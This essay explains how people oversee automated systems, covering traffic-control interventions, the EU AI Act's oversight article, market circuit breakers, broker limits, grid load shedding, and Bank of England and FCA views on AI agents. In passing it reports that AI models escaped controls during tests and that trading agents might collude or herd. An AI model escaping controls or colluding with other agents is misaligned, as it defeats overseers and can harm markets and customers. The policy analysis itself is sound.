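| 6 | Adjusts several processes and allows for side effects | Diverts traffic through two districts and retimes both |

Herrmann wants operators to record each intervention and their reasons for it, so that the organisation will change the system permanently if they keep making the same correction. He also expects managers to back employees who reject the software's decisions.

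He admits that he has little evidence. He derived the six levels by reasoning, and he knows of no complete interface of this kind to test. Experiments are difficult because people intervene in rare situations that researchers cannot easily reproduce. Limited corrections are also the wrong response to some failures. If an intruder has altered the central program, correcting one junction after another only delays the shutdown that the city needs, so the operator should also have an emergency stop.

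### Four modes in one control room

Supervision can be reserved for the situations that suit it. Sharma and Pursiainen's scheme for critical infrastructure has four modes: full automation, supervision, human approval and human command. They would choose among these by the complexity of the task, the consequences of an error, the time available and the operator's mental load. In their table of sectors, autonomous vehicles, drones and ships run under supervision in routine operation, and a person approves or commands their actions in emergencies. Hospital robots need a person's approval by default.

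A traffic centre could use all four modes on the same day. Junction controllers time the safety interval between greens without anyone watching, because the rule is simple and a person would be too slow. Adaptive software sets green times under supervision. An operator has to approve closing a tunnel, since this strands thousands of drivers and may send lorries through residential streets. In a flood, city officials decide which roads to keep open for ambulances, and the software works within their decision.

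Sharma and Pursiainen draw on the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 8200 to argue that more autonomy is acceptable only if people can still monitor the system, interrupt it and take control in time. This test is sensible, but their preference for more human control in emergencies is less well supported. They acknowledge that stress and too much information impair human judgement in a crisis, and they leave decisions to software where people are physically too slow. People should therefore make the decisions in an emergency only if they have time to do so.

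### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or do both.

As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

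- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure.

The reference to a safe state matters in traffic, where switching off every light would be dangerous. A safe halt would probably mean falling back on fixed signal timings. Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action, and Sharma and Pursiainen note that the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation. Under another article, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

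The infrastructure entry in the high-risk list covers AI systems used as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating and electricity. A safety component is, roughly, one whose failure could endanger people or property. AI that controls the signals at a junction might qualify, while a program that only forecasts next month's traffic probably would not. Software that only follows rules written by people may not meet the Act's definition of AI. The entry does not mention trading pauses or restocking programs.

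These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a separate law from the same package as the proposed change to Article 22 of the GDPR, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 and set new dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to systems on the high-risk list, including those in infrastructure, and the later one to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts. Even once the duties apply, Article 14 will not specify how many junctions one operator may watch or how quickly she must be able to respond.

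## The case for limits fixed in advance

Approval and supervision both rely on someone making a good decision at the time. People who favour fixed limits would rather decide beforehand and have software apply the decision. Junction controllers already work this way when they prevent two crossing streams of traffic from getting a green light at once, a rule engineers set before installing them.

### Deciding before the crisis

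An official who must decide during a crash whether to stop trading has a few minutes and incomplete figures, and is getting calls from people who stand to gain or lose. A committee that sets a threshold in a quiet year can study earlier crashes, hear objections and test the software. Its members also don't know whose shares will fall, so they have less reason to favour anyone.

A rule is also fast. On 16 March 2020, a halt across all US share markets began at 9:30:01, one second after trading opened. The time comes from *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates those markets.

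People can also plan around a rule they know. A fund manager who knows that trading will stop after a 7 per cent fall has to plan for being unable to sell, whereas if officials decide on the day, he can hope they will keep the market open long enough for him to sell. Officials gain this influence over his plans by giving up their freedom to decide otherwise, which is why defenders of fixed limits are wary of exceptions. But knowing the limit might tempt traders to sell before a halt stops them. The exchanges looked for this possible "magnet effect" after 2020.

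On this view people keep their authority over the software, but they exercise it by writing the rule, testing it and revising it.

### The crash of October 1987

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6 per cent. President Reagan asked a task force led by the investment banker Nicholas Brady to find out why. The Brady report (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988) attributed much of the fall to portfolio insurance, a strategy in which a fund limits its losses by selling more as prices fall. That day three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares, and three sold the equivalent of another $2.8 billion in index futures, contracts that let a fund bet on the whole market without trading each share. Other traders expected these sales and sold first, which pushed prices down and prompted the insurers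 to sell again.

In the four trading days up to that evening, only about 3 per cent of US shares changed hands, yet the market lost almost $1 trillion in value. The task force wrote of an "illusion of liquidity". Each fund had planned as if it could always find buyers, without considering that others would be selling at the same time.

The report recommended circuit breakers and gave three reasons. A pause gives firms time to settle their accounts and check that everyone can still pay. It also lets exchanges publish how far sell orders exceed buy orders, which may attract buyers looking for a bargain. Finally, a known limit makes it harder for a fund to believe it can sell huge amounts quickly, so fewer funds will adopt a strategy that depends on doing so. This third benefit comes before any crash, and only a rule announced in advance can provide it.

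The task force admitted that a halt can trap investors who want to leave and can disrupt hedging. But it argued that trading stops in a violent market anyway, and that planned halts would at least be coordinated. In October 1987 the New York exchange's automated order system clogged, telephone lines jammed, some dealers stopped responding and exchanges halted individual shares as they saw fit. This is a good argument for having a plan, but the failure of an order system during a 22 per cent fall does little to show whether trading should stop at 7 per cent, 12 per cent or some other threshold.

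John Phelan, who ran the New York exchange, agreed with much of the report but did not endorse more circuit breakers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Exchange Head Backs Panel’s Crash Analysis*. In May 1988 a government working group proposed halting trading after the Dow fell 250 points and again after 400. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said the halts were meant for extraordinary events in which the market seemed to be breaking down. He did not want to interfere with an orderly market that was falling sharply, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Circuit Breaker’ Proposed to Limit Markets’ Volatility*. The SEC approved the halts that October.

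### A firm's own checks and kill switch

A broker's computers can send thousands of orders before anyone notices the first bad one, so the broker's own systems apply the first limits. Under SEC Rule 15c3-5, the software of a broker with direct access to a market must reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a pre-set credit or capital threshold (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). It must also check the price and size of each order and reject those that look like mistakes, according to guidance from SEC staff.

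Suppose a broker caps each order at $5 million and each customer's total at $20 million. A customer's faulty program starts buying one share after another in orders of $4 million. Each order passes the size check. The fifth brings the total to $20 million, and the broker's software rejects the sixth. If *m* is the cap on one order, *M* the cap on the total and *n* the number of orders, the customer's exposure cannot exceed

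$$\min(n \times m,\; M)$$

This ceiling holds even if nobody is paying attention, whereas the value of approval depends on the reviewer's catch rate. But the ceiling limits only what the broker counts. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* criticises firms that exempt some order types from their price checks, or that set thresholds without considering how easily a share trades.

A rejected order never reaches the market, so nothing needs restarting, and the trader can correct the order and send it again. The broker sets the thresholds and must keep direct and exclusive control of them. Its surveillance staff must also receive immediate reports of completed trades, according to the SEC's adopting release on GovInfo. The chief executive certifies the controls every year, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. A trader may ask for a higher threshold during the day. FINRA has faulted firms with no procedure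 for such changes, and it expects someone to approve the change, record the reason and make sure a temporary increase expires.

The EU has similar requirements in RTS 6, a technical standard under MiFID II, its main law on financial markets. The article on pre-trade controls requires price collars, which block or cancel orders outside a set price range, and maximum order values, order volumes and numbers of messages. Firms must also count how often an algorithm repeats a strategy and disable it after a set number of repetitions, until a designated employee switches it back on. If a firm wants to send a blocked order anyway, its risk managers must check that particular trade and a designated person must authorise it.

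Firms must also have a kill switch. Article 12 of RTS 6, formally *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), requires a firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every venue. The firm prepares this control in advance, but someone usually has to decide when to use it and when to resume trading. The switch cannot reverse completed trades. If the faulty program has already bought $12 million of shares, the firm or its customer still owns them after the remaining orders are cancelled.

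### Price bands for a single share

Orders that look sensible individually can together push a price too far. After the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when the US market dropped about 9 per cent and then rebounded, exchanges introduced circuit breakers for single shares. Limit Up-Limit Down replaced these in 2013, according to an NYSE fact sheet. It sets price bands around a share's five-minute average price, and their width depends on the share. Cboe lists bands of 5 per cent for first-tier shares above $3, 10 per cent for second-tier shares above $3, and 20 per cent for shares in either tier between $0.75 and $3.

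If a second-tier share has an average price of $40, its bands are 10% below and above that, at $36 and $44. Suppose a clerk mistakenly offers 50,000 shares at any price, when buyers want only 30,000 at $36 or more. The exchange cannot sell the other 20,000 below $36, so they stay on offer at that price. If bargain hunters buy them within 15 seconds, trading never stops, and the band's only effect is to prevent some absurd trades.

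Suppose instead that the company has lost its largest customer. Nobody will pay $36, so after 15 seconds the listing exchange pauses trading. Five minutes later an auction reopens trading at $34.50, with new bands at $31.05 and $37.95. The SEC's order in the Federal Register (2013) says the pauses are meant to accommodate "more fundamental price moves", as opposed to mistakes and brief shortages of buyers. Nobody has to judge which of the two has happened, because trading pauses only if buyers don't step in within 15 seconds.

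But if the share slides from $40 to $34 over an hour, at 10 cents a minute, trading never pauses. In a steady fall, the five-minute average is roughly the price two and a half minutes ago, so it stays only about 25 cents above the current price. When the share reaches $34, it has lost 15 per cent, but the lower band is at about $30.83, still more than $3 away. A 10 per cent band stops trading in a steady fall only when the price is dropping by about 4 per cent a minute, however far it has already fallen.

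According to the LULD Plan website, the exchanges and FINRA run the plan together but must file any amendment with the SEC for approval. One recent amendment concerns night trading, which Nasdaq and NYSE Arca were due to start on 6 December 2026. According to the National Law Review's *23/5 Trading Begins Sunday* (2026), the temporary overnight bands depend on two prices, the official close and the last sale as of 7:30 p.m. They run from 20 per cent below the lower price to 20 per cent above the higher one. A share that closed at $40 and last sold at $38 could therefore trade between $30.40 and $48. Wider bands make sense at night because prices jump more for no good reason when fewer people are trading, but they also let larger mistakes through.

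### Market-wide halts

Every share can lose 7 per cent over a morning without any of them touching its band. The third layer therefore compares the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, with its previous day's close. The NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) gives the thresholds as falls of 7, 13 and 20 per cent. If the index closed at 6,000, the thresholds are 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800.

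A fall to either of the first two levels before 3:25 p.m. stops trading in all shares for 15 minutes, though each level can do so only once a day. After 3:25, trading continues despite such a fall, so that the market can close in an orderly way at four. A 20 per cent fall at any time ends trading for the day.

The first level of halt took effect on four days in March 2020. The SEC reports that each time, the New York exchange opened a conference call with regulators, clearing houses and other exchanges before the halt and kept it open until every security was trading again. More than 9,000 listings stopped on time, as did nearly all of about 900,000 options series, and exchanges cancelled roughly 5,000 options trades made after trading should have stopped. Shares reopened by auction, with all those in the S&P 500 trading within 15 minutes of the end of the halt and everything else within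 30. The SEC concluded that the halts had worked as designed, but found the evidence that they calmed prices inconclusive.

Nobody can adjust the thresholds in the middle of a crash. An exchange has to propose a change, the public can comment, and the SEC decides. When the New York Stock Exchange asked in July 2021 to make the current rules permanent, the SEC did not approve the request until March 2022.

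In the meantime, designated firms take part in at least one test a year and confirm that they can receive the messages that halt and resume trading, or tell the exchange which ones they could not process. The review also found that S&P Dow Jones Indices calculated the index in three separate places but had no completely independent backup, which the SEC order calls a single point of failure. If the index were wrong, the halt could come at the wrong time or not at all. The company said it intended to set up an independent calculation.

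### Purchasing caps and power cuts

Limits on a purchasing program resemble a broker's limits. The garden company could cap each compost order at 20,000 bags and the month's spending on compost at $200,000. Suppose a faulty forecast makes the software order 12,000 bags every few days, at $48,000 a time. Each order is well under the cap, but the fifth would bring the month's total to $240,000, so the monthly limit blocks it. The budget has to count orders when the software places them, because a fast program could otherwise spend the money several times over before the first invoice arrived. The purchasing manager may raise the budget, but the program may not, and the same rule should apply to an AI agent that buys for the company.

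Electricity grids use a harsher limit. Generators across a grid turn in step, at a frequency of 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America. When a power station fails, the others cannot make up the shortfall at once. The missing energy comes out of their spinning parts, which slow down, and the frequency falls. At first it changes at a rate of about

$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\frac{f_0 \times \Delta P}{2E}$$

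where *f*₀ is the normal frequency, Δ*P* the missing power and *E* the energy stored in the spinning parts. If a 50-hertz grid with 200 gigajoules of stored energy loses 2 gigawatts, the frequency falls by 0.25 hertz a second. Without any response it would reach 48.8 hertz in about five seconds.

Batteries and reserve power stations normally respond in time. If they don't, relays in local substations disconnect users in blocks, which engineers call load shedding. Each relay measures the frequency and needs no instruction from a control room. In Great Britain, relays disconnect the first block at 48.8 hertz and further blocks at lower frequencies, until demand no longer exceeds supply. Without load shedding, more generators would shut down to avoid damage, and the entire grid might lose power.

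On 9 August 2019 lightning struck a British transmission line, and a wind farm and a gas power station lost output at almost the same time. Automatic relays disconnected about 5 per cent of demand, or roughly a million customers, and the frequency recovered within minutes. The national control room then told local network companies when they could reconnect customers, and everyone had power again within about 45 minutes.

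No one could have chosen those million customers fairly in five seconds. Engineers choose which districts to disconnect, and at what frequencies, long beforehand under a grid code that the regulator oversees, and they can leave out places that must not lose power. But these choices go out of date. In 2019 the relays cut off Newcastle Airport. Disconnecting a district that now has many rooftop solar panels also relieves the grid less than planned, because it removes the panels' output along with the demand.

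### Cases that nobody foresaw

A limit covers only what the people who set it thought to measure, and critics object that the next crisis will be different. During the Flash Crash the market fell about 9 per cent, but the lowest threshold for a market-wide halt was 10 per cent, so there was no market-wide halt. Limits can also block sensible actions. For example, a hardware chain that caps sandbag orders may be unable to order enough before a flood.

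Defenders of fixed limits answer partly by adding limits that measure different things. A cap on orders restricts their size, the price bands restrict how fast prices move, and the market-wide halt restricts how far prices fall in a day. A trader who splits a huge sale into small orders will pass the order cap but may exceed his credit threshold or push the share price to the edge of its band. The recitals of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* call for different controls for different risks, with checks before an order, alerts during trading and further checks afterwards. Trading venues also apply their own price collars and order limits under *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls*, published by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. ESMA (2017), the EU's markets regulator, notes that clearing members, the firms that guarantee a client's trades, can screen each order against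 another set of limits.

Extra layers of protection help much less if they share a weakness. FINRA has found brokers that let a trading venue set their financial limits. Such a broker nominally has two layers of protection, but one wrong number at the venue can defeat both.

Another answer is to revise the limits regularly. The market-wide thresholds have changed several times:

| Approved | Thresholds | What prompted them |
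|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 and 400 points on the Dow, then about 12 and 19 per cent | The crash of 1987 |
| 1997 | 350 and 550 points | Share prices had risen so much that 250 points was only about 4.5 per cent |
| 1998 | 10, 20 and 30 per cent | The first halt, in October 1997, came after a fall of only 4.5 per cent |
| 2012 | 7, 13 and 20 per cent on the S&P 500 | The Flash Crash had not reached 10 per cent |

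The earliest thresholds for halting trading were set in points, so they tightened each year as the index rose and a fixed number of points became a smaller share of it, though nobody had decided to tighten them. Setting the thresholds as percentages fixed this. The other changes in 2012 followed advice from a committee that also wanted shorter halts and a broader index than the Dow, according to an exchange's filing in the Federal Register (2011). Halts at the first two levels now last 15 minutes, whereas a 10 per cent fall could once have closed the market for an hour.

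These revisions came after the old thresholds had proved wrong. Since 2022 the exchanges have had to review the rules after any one-day fall of more than 5 per cent, and to report to the SEC within six months of a halt, so they can now also learn from falls that stop short of a halt. Revision can still be slow. In October 2023 the exchanges proposed to move nearly all exchange-traded products (funds and similar investments that trade like shares) into the first tier of the price-band plan. A page of the LULD Plan's *Limit Up Limit Down* that carried a product list dated January 2026 still described the amendment as proposed.

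Finally, a rule can give someone the power to act outside it. Under the rules for night trading, a share stops trading overnight if its company is about to split its stock, merge or make certain other changes listed in the rules. The listing exchange may also halt trading in a share for any other company event if it judges that a halt is needed for a fair and orderly market, according to Mondaq's *23x5 Trading Comes To US Exchanges* (2026).

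A power to stop trading is easier to defend than a power to lift a limit. An unnecessary pause in one share usually just delays its traders, whereas raising a credit threshold exposes the firm to the loss the threshold was meant to prevent. The person asking for the increase is also likely to be the one under pressure that day, so it matters that someone outside the trading desk approves the exception and that it expires.

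Reserved discretion also brings back the need for a person who is paying attention. An exchange that may halt a share at two in the morning needs someone on duty who can recognise a reason to do it. The National Law Review reports that Nasdaq's overnight plan provides for dedicated surveillance staff.

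## The case for institutions that oversee the whole system

A broker sets its credit threshold to protect itself and its customers, and a shop caps its orders to protect its budget. Neither has much reason to consider what its software does to everyone else. Advocates of system-wide oversight think this neglect matters most when many programs act at once, and that only a body with a wider view and public authority can correct it.

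Suppose 100,000 customers of a bank let AI agents manage their savings, and each agent is set to move the money to another bank if the first bank's share price falls by 10 per cent. When the price falls that far, each agent moves £20,000, and the bank loses £2 billion in deposits within minutes. If it has only £1.5 billion in cash and assets it can sell quickly, it cannot pay everyone, even though every agent did what its owner wanted. Asking the owners to approve each transfer would not have helped much, since each of them was safer with her money elsewhere. A cap of £20,000 on each transfer would not have stopped any of them.

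No customer can see the other 99,999 withdrawals or has the right to stop them. A central bank could see them if banks had to report them quickly enough, and it could lend the affected bank money until the panic passed.

### Costs that fall on others

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which looks for risks to the UK financial system as a whole, has applied this reasoning to AI agents. A firm that adopts agents weighs its own gains against its own risks, but it may leave out harm that others might bear, such as more payment fraud or sharper price moves. The FPC warned in the *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) that firms' choices could therefore conflict with its public objectives.

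A small calculation shows how. Suppose a safeguard costs *K* a year and reduces the yearly chance of a serious failure by Δ*p*. The failure would cost everyone together *L*, and the firm would bear a share *s* of that. The firm gains from buying the safeguard if

$$s \times \Delta p \times L > K$$

but society gains if Δ*p* × *L* > *K*. Let the failure cost £500 million and the safeguard £2 million, and let the safeguard reduce the chance of failure by one percentage point. Society gains £5 million a year in avoided losses. A firm that would bear a tenth of the damage gains only £500,000, so it does not buy the safeguard. It would do so only if it bore more than 40 per cent of the damage. A regulator can require the safeguard anyway, or can raise *s* by making firms pay for the harm they cause to others.

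The argument needs reasonable estimates of *L* and Δ*p*, and nobody has those for AI agents yet. The committee also found little evidence in March that firms were using advanced AI for core decisions such as lending or trading, partly because firms thought the systems too unpredictable to be worth the risk. Firms' own caution was therefore limiting some of the risk that a regulator would otherwise have to limit, though the committee expected this to change, perhaps quickly.

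### Green's two-stage alternative

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, makes a different case for institutions. He thinks the human overseer is usually a false safeguard. His 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examines 41 policies that call for human oversight of public agencies' algorithms. Some restrict decisions that software makes alone. Others emphasise that officials are free to depart from the software's advice. A third group requires "meaningful" oversight, for instance through explanations or training for officials.

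All of these policies depend on an official being able to tell when the software is wrong. Green reviewed the research and concluded that people mostly cannot do this reliably. They defer to bad advice and reject good advice, and explanations often don't help. If he is right, these policies offer little protection.

The policy can also make flawed software look legitimate and shift blame onto the employee who approves its decisions, who becomes what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". This makes it easier for the managers who chose the software and the company that sold it to avoid blame.

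Green therefore wants to move the burden of proof to the agency before it adopts an algorithm. In the first stage, the agency must justify using an algorithm for this kind of decision at all. If it proposes human oversight as a safeguard, it must provide evidence that the oversight works. In the second stage, the public reviews the agency's case, and the agency may proceed only with democratic approval.

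Suppose a city's fire department wants software to choose which buildings to inspect, with inspectors free to change the list. The department would first test the inspectors on old cases, including 40 in which the software had missed a dangerous building. If the inspectors caught only four of those 40, the department could not present them as a safeguard. It would have to show that the software chose well without them, change their role and test again, or give up the plan. If the evidence was good enough, residents could then ask whether the software neglected poorer districts, and the city council would vote on the plan.

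The second stage has some precedent. Since 2019, San Francisco's departments have needed approval from the city's elected supervisors before acquiring surveillance technology.

Green's proposal deals well with the rubber-stamping problem, because an agency cannot count human review as a safeguard without testing it. But a test done before adoption goes out of date as the software, staff and workload change. A council majority may also approve a system whose mistakes fall mainly on a minority, such as people who claim benefits. Green also wrote about public agencies, whereas hedge funds and supermarkets can install software without voters' approval, so their systems need some other public control.

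### The Bank of England on AI agents

*Agents of change*, a speech Sarah Breeden (2026) gave to a central bankers' forum in Sintra on 30 June, set out what that control might look like in finance. Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that existing rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind, and that relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions was "unlikely to be realistic". She said that more sophisticated arrangements for governance and accountability might be necessary.

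This claim was about *all* actions, so it leaves room for a person to approve some of them. Breeden's example from retail payments shows why the distinction matters. So far, consumers mostly let agents recommend purchases but make the payments themselves. Companies are now working to automate payment too, so that a customer could tell an agent to refill the fridge. An agent that needed approval for every carton of milk would save the customer little trouble. The customer must instead consent once to many purchases, which Breeden named as an unsolved problem, along with who pays when a purchase is wrong or fraudulent.

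Breeden said that in trading, firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that agents could make a volatile market worse if they all responded to a trigger in the same way. The Bank was working with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, to simulate which design features might cause herding, where many participants make the same move at about the same time. She said this work could also explore remedies, such as building public objectives into the agents' goals, or adding a guardrail, similar to a circuit breaker or kill switch, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She presented such guardrails as a question for study and announced no decision to introduce them.

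The FPC's later statements expressed more concern but went little further. At its June meeting, the committee concentrated on cyber attacks. It judged that system-wide monitoring would become more important and asked whether firms might need shared infrastructure to recover from an attack, according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026). In September, it said that recent incidents in which AI models had escaped controls during tests reinforced its calls for firms to prepare, according to LBC's *AI hacking incidents heighten risks to financial security, Bank of England warns*.

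The same month, Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, called for an AI kill switch (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). The phrase can mean a firm's ability to stop its own AI agents or an official's power to stop every firm's. The first has a close parallel in existing rules for trading algorithms, but the second would be a large new power.

In November, the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) described difficulties in controlling both single agents and "multi-agent dynamics". The committee's headline judgements that month did not include a market-wide guardrail for AI trading. The committee thought that agents might speed up movements of deposits and investments and leave authorities less time to respond, even if each agent worked as intended, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). It still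 considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, and wanted safeguards to grow as firms gave agents more authority. Earlier that month, committee member Jonathan Hall had warned that trading agents might also collude, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026).

Detailed results from a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) cover 105 firms, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Eighty per cent of them had deployed agents, mostly to support human decisions. Business Quarter reports that 46 per cent had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22 per cent had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2 per cent, about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. The firms that chose to answer may not be typical.

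For now, British regulators hold each firm responsible for its own agents. The FCA told Parliament in October that it was not asking for new powers over AI, Legal 500 reported. In November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out what it expects of firms. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*, senior managers and the firm remain responsible even if another company supplies the agent, and the firm must show that it can control the risks in real time and under stress. This approach is sensible, but it does not solve the deposit problem, because every bank and every customer in that example could show that their own agent was under control.

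International standards have not yet solved this problem either. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, began consulting on sound practices for adopting AI on 10 June 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026), it called on financial institutions to create safeguards. In late November, Business Quarter described the result as 12 practices in areas such as management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management. These mostly concern what happens inside a firm. The FSB also cannot enforce them, so national authorities must decide whether to turn them into rules.

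### Central-bank support that starts automatically

If a crisis lasts only an hour, even an institution that oversees the whole system may act too late. Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann, two economists who study financial crises, argue in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024) and related essays that AI could compress a crisis from days or weeks into minutes or hours. In a panic, a fund should hold its assets if others hold theirs, but sell first if they are about to sell. AI systems can make this choice and act on it much faster than a committee can meet.

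They therefore propose that central banks set up support that starts automatically under rules announced in advance. This support might do its work before anyone uses it. Suppose a fund owns a bond that will be worth £100 if the market stays calm. It can sell now for £95. If it waits and others panic, it will get a lower price, *F*. With *q* as the chance of a panic, the fund does better to wait if

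$$(1 - q) \times 100 + q \times F > 95$$

If a panic would push the price to £70, the fund should sell if it thinks a panic is more than about 17 per cent likely. But if the central bank has promised to buy any amount at £90 as soon as the price falls that far, the fund should wait unless it thinks a panic is more than 50 per cent likely. Other funds make the same calculation, so each has less reason to fear that the rest will sell. A promise that everyone believes may cost the central bank nothing. Danielsson and Uthemann compare it to short-term interest rates, which stay near the official rate because traders know that the central bank can and will act.

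Central banks have generally preferred to decide case by case when to intervene. In September 2022, British government bond prices collapsed after the government announced unfunded tax cuts, and pension-related funds had to sell bonds to raise cash, which pushed prices down further. The Bank of England announced on 28 September, five days after the tax cuts, that it would buy bonds, and it bought about £19 billion of them over the next two and a half weeks. It has since created a standing facility to lend to insurers and pension funds against government bonds, but officials still decide when to activate it.

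They have good reasons to keep that choice. A falling price does not show whether a bond is cheap because of panic or because the borrower is in trouble. If the bond in the example turns out to be worth only £60, a promise to buy at £90 gives its owners £30 of public money per bond. Either cause can also trigger a trading pause, but a mistaken pause does far less harm. Funds that expect a rescue may also keep less cash and take more risk. Danielsson and Uthemann acknowledge that traders could exploit a badly designed facility, though they think a transparent one can limit the problem by removing the need to use it. A facility could also trigger loans instead of purchases, for a few days and against only the safest bonds, so that officials have time to decide on anything larger.

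### The nickel market on 8 March 2022

The London Metal Exchange (LME), a private company but one with public duties to keep its market orderly, had plenty of discretion when the price of nickel went out of control. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had raised fears about nickel supplies, and the price rose from roughly $29,000 a tonne on Friday 4 March to about $48,000 at Monday's close. Early on Tuesday it passed $100,000.

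The exchange's electronic system had price bands that rejected orders too far from recent prices, but operations staff could change them. Overnight, as buyers' orders reached the limits, the relatively junior employees on duty widened the bands and later suspended them, which let the price rise faster. In its final notice of March 2025, the FCA found that the exchange had not properly trained these employees to recognise a disorderly market, and that they did not alert senior managers in time. The FCA fined the exchange about £9.2 million for inadequate systems and controls, its first fine for an exchange of this kind.

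Senior managers took over in the morning. The exchange suspended nickel trading at 8.15, and its chief executive, Matthew Chamberlain, decided to cancel all nickel trades made since midnight, worth about $12 billion.

The exchange's clearing house estimated that it would have to demand almost $20 billion from its members, and this weighed heavily in that decision. A clearing house stands between buyers and sellers and collects cash from whichever side is losing to pay the other side. A member who had promised to deliver 10,000 tonnes at $48,000 a tonne would be losing $320 million at a price of $80,000, roughly where nickel stood when trading stopped. Managers feared that several members would default and spread losses to the rest.

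The managers knew much less about who had made the bets. Tsingshan, a Chinese producer, had a very large position that lost money as nickel rose, mostly held through private deals with banks that the exchange could not fully see. The exchange later required members to report such deals every week. With better information, it might have acted days earlier, when a smaller measure could have been enough.

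Elliott and Jane Street, two investment firms that had sold nickel at the high prices, sued over their lost profits. Elliott claimed $456 million. They argued, among other things, that the exchange lacked the power to cancel the trades and should have consulted those affected. The High Court rejected the claims in November 2023, and the Court of Appeal dismissed Elliott's appeal in October 2024. The judges held that the exchange's rules allowed it to cancel trades and that it did not have to consult the firms first.

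These rulings support the power to intervene, but they are weaker evidence on whether Chamberlain chose well. A court in such a case decides whether a decision was lawful and rational, and several different decisions can be both. The FCA's fine does not settle the question either, because it concerned the exchange's controls, not the cancellation itself.

The case supports institutional power in one respect, since only someone responsible for the entire market could have cancelled the trades. But the exchange also weakened its own safeguards by letting junior staff remove the automatic price bands in the middle of the night, and senior managers then had to use a much harsher measure. A better rule would let night staff narrow the bands or stop trading, but require a senior manager to widen them. After the crisis the exchange introduced a daily price limit of 15 per cent. Applied to Monday's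 closing price, that limit would have kept nickel below about $55,300 on Tuesday. Some buyers would have found no sellers at that price, but the exchange would have had the whole day to find out why.

### Emergency geofencing in California

California gave its emergency services a narrower power, over driverless cars. Under Assembly Bill 1777, which the governor signed in September 2024, an emergency official can send a manufacturer an "emergency geofencing message" marking out an area. Within two minutes, the manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area. These duties took effect in July 2026.

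Suppose a gas main leaks under a busy street. The fire officer in charge marks out 12 blocks and notifies each company with cars in the city. She does not need to know how many cars are inside, what they are doing or how their software plans a route. Each company knows that and can instruct its cars, but it cannot know that the firefighters will soon need the street to the north for their hoses. So the law divides the decision according to who has the information.

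The company has two minutes to instruct its cars to leave, but the cars may take longer to do so, for example if one is stuck behind a fire engine. For such cases the law also requires a telephone line for emergency officials and a device in each car that lets people nearby speak to a remote operator. A new jam may also form just outside the boundary if three companies send their cars out along the same street, or if an officer marks out too large an area.

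A geofence also works better for emergencies with a clear location than for those that affect a whole city. In December 2025, six months before these duties began, robotaxis stopped in the streets of San Francisco during a power cut. A message telling them to leave an area would have done little to help, because the cars could not determine how to proceed.

### Local knowledge, conflicts of interest and delay

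The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic argument against central direction in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that much useful knowledge is about particular times and places, and that the people who have it cannot pass all of it to a central office. For example, a shop manager knows that one landscaping firm bought the compost, while a regulator sees only a jump in sales. But Hayek was writing about planning an economy, and emergency powers require much less knowledge. The fire officer can clear 12 blocks without planning anyone's journey. An institution that kept the cars out for a month and chose their routes would soon need local knowledge that it could not fully collect.

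Central action also makes mistakes larger. If 20 firms each stop their trading software by mistake on 1 per cent of days, there is on average one needless stop every five days. If one official controls all 20 and is wrong just as often, the average number of stops is the same, but all 20 firms stop together about once every 100 days, and the market loses all its automated buyers and sellers. The official should therefore need stronger evidence than a single firm does, or start with a milder measure such as slowing trading.

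Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid. The LME's clearing house belonged to the same group as the exchange, and a wave of defaults would have hurt it. Cancelling the trades helped members who owed money and cost the sellers their profits. Even if the managers thought only of the market, the sellers had reason to doubt it. Public bodies have interests too: a regulator may hesitate to halt a market because the halt would reveal that it had missed a problem, and a city that runs buses competes with robotaxis. It helps to have a public record of the reasons for an intervention, an outside review, and a right to compensation if the institution misused its power. A court heard the nickel sellers' case, but only after the exchange had cancelled the trades.

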